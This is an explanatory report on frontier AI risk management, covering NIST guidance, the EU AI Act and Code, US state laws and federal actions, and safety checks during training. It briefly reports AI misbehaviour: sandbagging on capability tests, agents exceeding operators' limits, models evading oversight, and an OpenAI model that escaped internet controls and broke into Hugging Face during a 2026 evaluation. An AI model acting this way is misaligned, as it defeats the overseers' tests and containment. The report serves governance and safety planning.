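# Risk management for frontier AI models: unacceptable-risk thresholds, stopping development, and required red-teaming

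## What the NIST framework asks of everyone and what is added for frontier models

AI risk management means finding out what harm an AI system could do, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and acting on the decision. A leading reference for it in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF), published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and standards. NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI, whether the system sorts job applications or answers medical questions.

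That general advice fits some AI systems badly. A general-purpose AI model (also called a foundation model) is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. NIST and others have written further guidance for these models. Like the AI RMF itself, nearly all of it is voluntary unless a statute or contract makes it binding. Legal duties come from other sources, such as the European Union's AI Act, and developers have also published their own commitments.

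### Risk and the four functions

*Framing Risk* (2023), the part of NIST's framework that lays out its basic concepts, defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. NIST does not fix a formula for combining them. The choice matters because the simplest formula, multiplication, can give the same result for risks that few people would manage in the same way. For example, a 1 in 10 chance of injuring 100 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring a million both come to an expected 10 injuries.

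The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities. Map means identifying risks in the setting where people will use the system, Measure means testing and rating the system, and Manage means deciding whether to avoid, reduce or accept each risk. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, a team would decide under Govern who has the authority to take it offline, and under Map it would list the ways a wrong dose could reach a patient. Under Measure, the team would test how often the chatbot gets doses wrong, and under Manage it would decide whether that rate is low enough to launch. Each function has numbered subcategories. Manage 1.1, for example, calls for deciding whether development or deployment should proceed, so this decision is part of standard practice for every AI system.

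NIST acknowledges that AI risks are hard to measure. Reliable metrics are lacking, and those that exist can be too simple or open to gaming. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in use, and a risk may be dormant early in a system's life and grow later. NIST also cautions that failure to measure a risk does not show whether it is high or low, which is important for new models.

### The sentence on ceasing

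NIST considers it unrealistic to eliminate all risk and says that trying to can waste resources. Most of its advice is about putting effort where the risk is greatest. However, when a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, NIST says that both development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently ...". It gives a non-exhaustive list of such situations: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already happening, or catastrophic risks are present.

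NIST's AI RMF does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Tolerance depends on the use, may change over time, and may differ between organisations with different priorities and resources. Where no law or professional standard sets the level, NIST says organisations should define a "reasonable" one themselves.

The NIST framework says development should stop when risk is unacceptable, but it lets each developer decide how much risk to tolerate. Suppose two developers each estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe. If one has set its tolerance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000, the first can continue while the second should stop, and both will have followed the framework. A developer that set its tolerance high enough would never have to stop, whatever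 its tests found.

NIST presents its three examples of unacceptable risk without mentioning anyone's tolerance, so they could be read as a minimum standard for everybody, under which an organisation may choose to stop earlier but not later. This reading softens the conflict and is probably the more natural one. It works fairly well for harm that is already happening, since outsiders can observe the harm and argue about whether it is severe. It works much less well for catastrophic risk, because every frontier model arguably carries some small chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The words "catastrophic risks are present" would stop all frontier development if taken literally and none if taken loosely, so they need a number, or some substitute for one, to have a definite meaning.

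NIST concedes part of this. It writes that there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable", to the extent that the problems of specifying risk tolerance remain unsolved.

The usual remedy is an unacceptable-risk threshold, a level of risk set in advance above which development or deployment must not continue. Nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so developers often use a capability threshold instead. This is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, that triggers safeguards or a stop. The sentence on ceasing also leaves open who makes the decision, what stopping "in a safe manner" involves, and what evidence would show that a risk has become manageable enough to resume.

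### What NIST added for generative AI

In July 2024, NIST filled in some of this with a profile, its term for a document that adapts the AI RMF to one technology, sector or setting. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, covers models that generate text, images, audio and other content. It names twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, easier cyberattacks, confidently stated falsehoods, and leaks of private data. It suggests many actions to address these risks, each tied to a subcategory of the framework. Like the framework, the profile is voluntary, and NIST notes that not every action suits every organisation.

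The actions most closely related to stopping development or deployment fall under Govern 1.3, which covers how much risk management an organisation needs given its risk tolerance. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them as part of "go/no-go" approval for deployment. It also suggests that, before developing highly capable models, they write a test plan and a response policy covering weapons-related and offensive cyber capabilities. They should also ask affected communities which uses would be unacceptable, and "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk.

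That last item turns a principle into a plan that an auditor could ask to see, but the suggested action doesn't specify when the organisation must carry out the plan. The neighbouring action on risk tolerance is also stronger in one respect and weaker in another. In it, NIST repeats its three examples of unacceptable risk but changes the last from catastrophic risks that "are present" in the 2023 version to large-scale risks that "could occur" in the 2024 version. The newer wording covers more situations because a possibility is enough, but under it the organisation should only re-evaluate its risk tolerance, whereas under the 2023 wording it should cease.

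The profile is more concrete about how to stop safely. NIST suggests protocols for deactivating a system when necessary and lists points to consider when retiring one: what happens to its data, whether information could leak afterwards, which other systems depend on it, and whether users have become emotionally entangled with it. Switching a system off can itself cause harm, for example if a hospital's software relies on a model that is withdrawn overnight.

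NIST also suggests using independent evaluations whose type and rigour match the risk, involving national security professionals where a system may raise national security risks, and protecting whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to public safety. It also recommends red-teaming, a form of testing in which people or programs try to make a model cause or assist harm.

The profile has one large limitation for frontier models, which NIST acknowledges. NIST considered only risks for which empirical evidence existed at the time of writing, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. On biological weapons, for instance, it cited research in which language models from 2024 and earlier gave minimal assistance beyond an ordinary search engine. A developer training a model more capable than any before it also needs to consider harms that have no record yet. The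 suggested test plan for weapons and cyber capabilities addresses only some of these harms.

### What the Berkeley Profile adds for frontier developers

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), known as the Berkeley Profile, is the fuller attempt to close the gap. It adapts the AI RMF mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and has no official standing. Version 1.1, dated January 2025, includes actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile and adds to them.

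The first reason to ask more of these developers is that their models have so many uses. The AI RMF treats risk as dependent on context, and a general-purpose model is used in many contexts. NIST had already observed that a system's developer often does not know how others will use it, while those who deploy it may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. Each can assume that the other has dealt with the problem. Barrett and colleagues propose that an organisation should take on the risk assessment tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain have. Under this rule, the developer tests for dangerous abilities because it has the fullest access to the model, while a hospital using the model remains the better judge of what a wrong answer would do on its wards.

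Emergent behaviour is another reason. Developers do not specify everything a large model can do, and people discover some of its abilities and weaknesses only by working with it at length. Checking a finished model against a list of intended functions would miss them.

Wide reuse of a model also adds risk, because a single flaw can make every product built on it fail in the same way at the same time, including in high-stakes settings. NIST attributes this reuse to the difficulty of training foundation models, which leads many organisations to rely on the same few. A fault that would be a minor problem in one company's software can then become a problem for a whole society.

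From this Barrett and colleagues draw nine high-priority steps. They call these the baseline, or minimum expectations, for anyone who uses the profile:

1. Check or update all the steps below whenever deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of, or investment in, development or deployment.
2. Take responsibility for the risk tasks that the organisation is best placed to do.
3. Set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks.
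4. Identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and their effects on people, including on fundamental rights.
5. Identify whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic impacts.
6. Use red teams and adversarial testing, as part of extensive interaction with the model, to find dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and other emergent properties.
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.
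8. Apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits, growth in small increments, and release in stages.
9. Report risk factors to those who need to know about them, among them regulators, downstream developers and affected communities.

Two of these steps change standard practice more than the rest. The first step moves the go/no-go decision, a recorded decision on whether the next stage may begin, to before the money is spent. A developer that first considers this question when the model is ready for release has already built a model it might have decided not to build. The step on tracking guards against the common failure of dropping a risk from the record because no test for it exists. This fits NIST's caution that failure to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is either large or small.

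The step on thresholds is weaker than it looks because its example of an unacceptable risk quotes NIST's vague sentence on ceasing development. A developer could satisfy the wording with a threshold that no model would ever reach. The step does, however, require developers to produce a threshold. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers document which controls they considered and the reasons for their choices, and publish much of this, so an outsider could at least notice an absurdly high threshold. Developers may hold back sensitive details, such as security flaws, particularly if auditors or similar bodies can see them.

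Version 1.1 also gives more space to sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test for hazardous capabilities. Sandbagging can undermine any threshold that depends on test results. Barrett and colleagues left some issues for future versions, including the special problems of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own.

### Guidance under revision

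US agencies have since written about agents directly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published jointly by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. An executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name?" (November 2026). The practices cover incidents in which an agent, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits. One practice is to shut down the undesired activity. Another is to verify and strengthen containment before letting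 the agent resume, which gives the condition "until risks can be sufficiently managed" a practical meaning for at least this kind of incident.

The AI RMF is also changing. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes on the framework's page. The sentence on ceasing concerns none of those subjects. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on December 9 and invited public comment. The draft keeps the names of the four functions. The 2023 text remains the finished version, and the wording on ceasing will not be settled until NIST issues a final successor. A developer whose safety policy relies on that sentence would do well to write the commitment into the policy itself, so that it still applies if NIST changes the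 wording.

The table sets the AI RMF's standard practice beside the additions in the two profiles. All of it is voluntary.

| Task | AI RMF, for any AI system | Generative AI Profile, 2024 | Berkeley Profile, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Document the likelihood and size of each impact | Write a test plan for weapons and cyber capabilities before developing highly capable models | Look for routes to catastrophic impact; track risks that nobody can yet measure |
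| Setting thresholds | Determine and document the organisation's own risk tolerance | Set minimum thresholds for approval; re-evaluate tolerance where large-scale risks could occur | Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
| Red-teaming | Have practices in place that make testing possible | Test adversarially at regular intervals | Search for dangerous capabilities and emergent properties through extensive interaction |
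| Deciding whether to go on | Determine whether development or deployment should proceed | Build the thresholds into go/no-go policy for deployment | Revisit every high-priority step before each major stage or investment |
| Stopping | Cease safely when risk is unacceptable | Devise a plan to halt; have protocols for deactivation | Scale up in increments and release in stages |
| Outside checks | Collect feedback from people outside the team | Commission independent evaluations in proportion to the risk; protect whistleblowers | Use independent audits; report risk factors to regulators and downstream developers |

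## Which models are covered and what the law requires

The main laws on frontier models apply to developers based on how much computation they use in training. This is measured in floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, and a developer can estimate the total from its plans before renting any chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

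### Counting the operations

The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, hence the six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

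6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This model reaches 90 per cent of the EU threshold and 9 per cent of California's. It would cross the EU threshold if trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. To cross California's on that much data, it would need a trillion parameters. Some large models use only a subset of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only those.

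A model that falls just below a threshold may cross it with further training. The EU test counts cumulative training, and SB 53 expressly includes any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the developer in the example uses another 2 × 10²⁴ operations for reinforcement learning, its total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the EU presumption applies. A team that counts only the first long training run can easily miss this change.

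A model below the EU threshold can still fall under the Act. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The example model took 90 times that many operations, so its provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) must meet the ordinary duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its computing total (European Commission, 2025).

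The EU threshold is still 10²⁵ after the Act's latest revision, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant articles as amended in July 2026. The Commission can change the threshold, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the legislature should update the state law's definitions.

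The computing power used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, and a model can gain ability after training if its users give it tools or more computing power. The test can therefore miss a small, efficient model that is dangerous, and it increasingly catches models that are well behind the frontier. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models say they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

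There is still a good argument for counting operations, because a developer can know in advance whether the law will apply and outsiders can check, at least roughly. A test of dangerous abilities can't give developers that advance knowledge, since a model must be trained before it can be tested. SB 53 lists both advance knowledge and outside verification among the qualities that any revised definition should have. Computing power is probably defensible as a first filter, but a developer whose model does well on a weapons test should not assume it is safe because training used only 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

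California also sets a revenue threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to a "large frontier developer", which has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained using 2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but does not have to write a risk framework.

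### Internal models, open weights and later changes

SB 53 applies even if a company trains a model and never releases it, because the law's definition of a frontier developer depends on training. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The public sees much less, because the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law and the law's transparency report is due only when the developer makes a model available to a third party.

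The EU position is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows in its annotated copy of Article 55. Yet Article 55 covers risks from development as well as from release and use. A provider must also notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The rules therefore at least partly cover a model intended for European customers while it is still in training, but they may not cover one that its developer uses only for its own research, outside Europe, and never intends to sell there.

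An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the parameters of the finished model, so that anyone can run or alter a copy. The EU excuses open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. SB 53 has no exception for them, and publishing weights counts as deployment because it lets third parties copy and modify the model.

Few people who modify an existing model fall under either law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under EU guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the fine-tuning would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations, which hardly anyone would do. SB 53 counts the original training and the fine-tuning together when determining whether a model is a frontier model,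 but a person is a frontier developer only if that person used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

Sparing small firms makes sense when they are adapting a model to summarise contracts, but less so when someone removes a model's safeguards. Removing them can take a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model, so neither compute test covers it.

The Berkeley Profile advises assigning each task to whoever has the information or ability to do it. This advice isn't binding, but it fits this problem better than a compute test does. A developer that plans to publish weights should test how easily others could remove the safeguards, because only it can still decide not to publish them. A biotechnology company that then trains the model further on virology papers should test what the new training added, since the original developer may never hear of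 it. EU guidance instead divides legal duties by role. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original provider keeps the duties attached to the model unless it has expressly excluded the EU market, while a company that builds the model into a product takes on the duties attached to the product. Where the law assigns a task to nobody, the companies would do well to assign it by contract.

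### The European Union: testing by law, stopping by code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2025. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (red-teaming). Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 does not mention risk thresholds or a point at which development must stop. A provider that can't reduce a risk in any other way may have to hold the model back to "mitigate" that risk, but the article does not specify how much risk may remain.

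A code of practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary, gives the details. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out how a provider can show that it meets Article 55, but they warn that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

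A signatory writes a framework and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The signatory runs lighter tests at set points during training and, at a minimum, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. For the main systemic risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

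When judging whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory must leave a safety margin between the worst plausible estimate and the threshold. The margin has to allow for abilities that tests missed, gains in ability after the test, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a tier begins at 60 per cent on some test and the model scores 50. If testers think they may have missed 8 points and that later improvements could add 5, the signatory should treat the tier as reached.

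The Code adds a rule that Article 55 lacks. Signatories may proceed with development, release or use only if they have found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, signatories must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding. This goes further than NIST's sentence on ceasing, because a foreseeable breach is enough to trigger it. One weakness is that signatories choose their own risk tiers, although they must justify them to the AI Office. Another is that the specific steps are about keeping a model from customers, so a requirement to halt training follows only from the general reference to development.

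The Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require safeguards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

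In the EU, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on grounds of risk. It calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice", however, and intends to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Staffing may also limit its use of these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

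### California, New York and Illinois: keeping one's own rules

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

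The definition leaves out information that is already public in a substantially similar form, such as in a textbook. The public source can't itself be a foundation model, so a rival's chatbot doesn't count.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews the results before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. It also doesn't explicitly require red-teaming, though assessing these capabilities would be hard without something like it.

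Companies must comply with their own frameworks, and California's Attorney General can sue those that don't for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For example, a company would be in violation if its framework promised not to release a model above a certain capability level without a certain safeguard, and it released one anyway. But if the framework promises only that senior staff will "consider" a pause, the company complies even if they consider it briefly and decide to continue.

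A company can also change the framework. It must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but the law does not forbid it from raising a threshold that its next model is about to cross. The safeguards against this are public disclosure and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

Companies therefore have a reason to promise little in the document that the state can enforce. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that addresses SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Having two documents is legitimate, but readers need to check which one contains a promise to know whether breaking it carries a penalty.

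Earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but legislators left both out of SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the lighter approach as a way to produce evidence: companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose what they do, and gives public bodies a way to check. The paper calls SB 53 a first step and says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies it should cover. The approach is reasonable if stronger rules follow once the evidence comes in, but without them the state will have no power to stop the risks it has documented.

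New York's law is nearly a copy, but it is not yet in force. Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue tests and the same duty to comply with one's own framework. It differs in a few places:

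- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.
- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any departure from quarterly summaries of internal risk.
- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts. The office does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

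Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the first state law to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires developers to have a framework and comply with it. Those duties and the audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in all of them. The penalties match New York's, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

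These fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and expose internal documents, which may well deter companies more than the fines.

### The federal government: voluntary terms and one forced withdrawal

The US federal government has relied on orders, agreements and older powers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' "Trump administration finalizes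 AI framework, official says." The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it contains thresholds, or what happens to a model that does badly.

According to the same Lawfare analysis, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. The analysis also reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and it calls the result a licensing system in practice. The episode showed that a US agency can take a frontier model off the market within days. But export controls govern who may receive a technology. They gave developers no published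 risk limit, so a company couldn't have worked out from the rules alone when to stop or what would let it resume.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). A company could meet the December deadline without deciding what level of risk would make it stop development, though the January standards could include such thresholds.

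The table gives the position in December 2026. "Own framework" means the document that the developer itself writes.

| Instrument and status | Must it set thresholds? | Must it red-team? | Must it obey its thresholds? | Must it stop? | Who enforces, and with what penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: law, enforceable since August 2026 | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | If the Commission requires restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission; higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover |
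| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter: voluntary | Yes, as risk tiers | Must evaluate; red-teaming is one listed method | Yes, with a safety margin | Yes, until risk is acceptable | No penalty of its own; a way to show compliance with Article 55 |
| California SB 53: law, in force | Must describe how it defines them | Not by name | Yes, as its own framework provides | Only if its own framework requires it | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
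| New York RAISE Act: law, from January 1, 2027 | Must describe this in detail | Not by name | Yes, as its own framework provides | Only if its own framework requires it | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act: law, framework duties from January 1, 2028 | Must describe how it defines them | Not by name | Yes, as its own framework provides | Only if its own framework requires it | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
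| June 2026 order and testing framework: voluntary | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No licensing requirement |
| Commerce Department action: June 12 to July 1, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, for two Anthropic models | Commerce Department, under export controls |
| White House Accord: voluntary | Control standards due January 31, 2027 | Not among the dated steps | Not among the dated steps | Not among the dated steps | Voluntary; outside auditors due by December 31 |

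### Proposals that are not yet law

In every American law in the table, the developer decides how much risk is too much. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes giving governments part of that decision. It calls for mandatory government testing of the models that define the frontier before they are released. It argues that these models may have abilities nobody has seen before, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. The test results would inform decisions about which models may proceed and under what safeguards.

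Mandatory testing alone wouldn't stop a release, since a developer could still release a model that tested badly. Microsoft's proposals partly address this. The company asks governments to set safety standards and to place graduated limits on AI that conducts AI research autonomously. It also wants laws, passed in advance, that would let authorities move from extra testing to conditions on deployment and, if necessary, to restrictions on computing power. The effect would depend largely on where the standards are set and whether governments can hire enough people to run the tests. Doubts about the EU's AI Office suggest that staffing is a practical problem, and slow testing could delay safe models as easily as dangerous ones. Large companies such as Microsoft could also afford the tests more easily than small ones, although limiting the requirement to models at the true frontier reduces that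 worry.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026). Banning traits avoids having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but the ban's scope then depends on how Congress words the list. Reason objects that the list would cover systems already in use. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

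Developers can write a stricter framework without waiting for any of this. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) hosts a template that combines the duties in SB 53 with the EU Code's measures, adds best practices, and marks the source of each passage. Under the template, the developer compares its risk results with the tiers and checks whether its safeguards are strong enough for the measured risk. A large developer that published such a text as its SB 53 framework would be legally required in California to comply with all of it, including the parts that began as advice.

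## Assessing risk before and during training

Signatories of the EU Code must complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. That check alone would come too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, one of the company's models got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), so a check timed for that model's release would never have taken place.

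Model weights can also be stolen before release. A training run saves usable copies of the weights long before it ends, and the early copies lack any safeguards the developer planned to add later. Barrett and colleagues note that after a leak, the developer effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build with those weights. Security therefore has to match the abilities the developer expects the model to have, because the weights can already be stolen by the time a test confirms those abilities.

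Companies also use models internally before releasing them to the public. Barrett and colleagues hold developers responsible for early-stage risks, even in research projects and systems their developers never plan to share.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards during development only for models that reach "Critical", its top capability threshold, whatever the plans for release. Models that reach "High" need them only before deployment. The July research model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was a different model, Astra, that OpenAI suspected in August of reaching Critical. The Critical threshold was probably too late a point to start requiring safeguards during development.

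### Nine points for assessment

Under Govern 1.5, the AI RMF subcategory on regular review, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to identify possible uses from the planning stage and possible misuses at every major stage. They also recommend repeating the work on misuse at planned milestones or once a year, whichever comes first. Reassessment matters most before a new frontier training run, when a developer can consider what its last model turned out to do "before incurring the expenditures and risks of the next big training run".

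This is voluntary advice, and it leaves much of the detail to the developer. The table shows one way to fill it in.

| Point | What the developer can know | What it measures | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Intended size, data, tools and uses | Incidents and test results from the previous model | Whether to prepare a run, and which risks need tests |
| Forecast | A range of likely abilities | Trends in earlier models' scores | What security and containment must be ready first |
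| Pilot models | Whether the training method causes problems at small scale | Prediction error, abilities and behaviour of small models | Whether to scale up, and by how much |
| Checkpoints | Abilities so far, compared with the forecast | Short automated tests on saved copies | Continue, test in depth or stop |
| End of pretraining | Broad knowledge and skill, but little about conduct as an agent | Dangerous abilities, after light further training | Whether to start reinforcement learning, and with which tools |
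| Reinforcement learning | How the model pursues goals | Cheating, deception and attempts to leave the test environment | Continue, repair the training tasks or stop |
| Internal deployment | Conduct in real work with real access | Behaviour on replayed staff tasks; alerts | Who may use the model, and for what |
| Release | How it stands up to outsiders who want to misuse it | Full abilities and the strength of safeguards | Release, restrict or hold back |
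| Monitoring | Actual use and misuse | Incidents, new tools and later modifications | Keep, restrict or withdraw; what to change in the next plan |

### Before the run

A developer might plan to train a successor to its current model with 10²⁶ operations, five times the 2 × 10²⁵ used for the current one. At the planning stage, its best evidence about the successor is the current model. If that model sometimes works around restrictions, the developer should assume that the successor will too, and more skilfully.

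The developer then writes down a forecast for each dangerous ability, such as a score of 40 to 60 per cent on a test of hacking skill. The main use of a forecast is to gain time. In its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI planned to forecast risks so that it would have lead time for safety and security measures. A written range also helps the developer notice problems early. If a checkpoint scores 65 per cent, the developer has misunderstood something about the run and should find out what, even if its threshold for stopping is 80 per cent.

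Barrett and colleagues include incremental scale-up among their risk controls under Manage 1.3, the subcategory on responding to high-priority risks. The developer increases the scale in steps and tests after each one. Pil ​ots that use 1, 3 and 10 per cent of the planned computing power together add 14 per cent to the total, but developers often train small models anyway to tune their methods.

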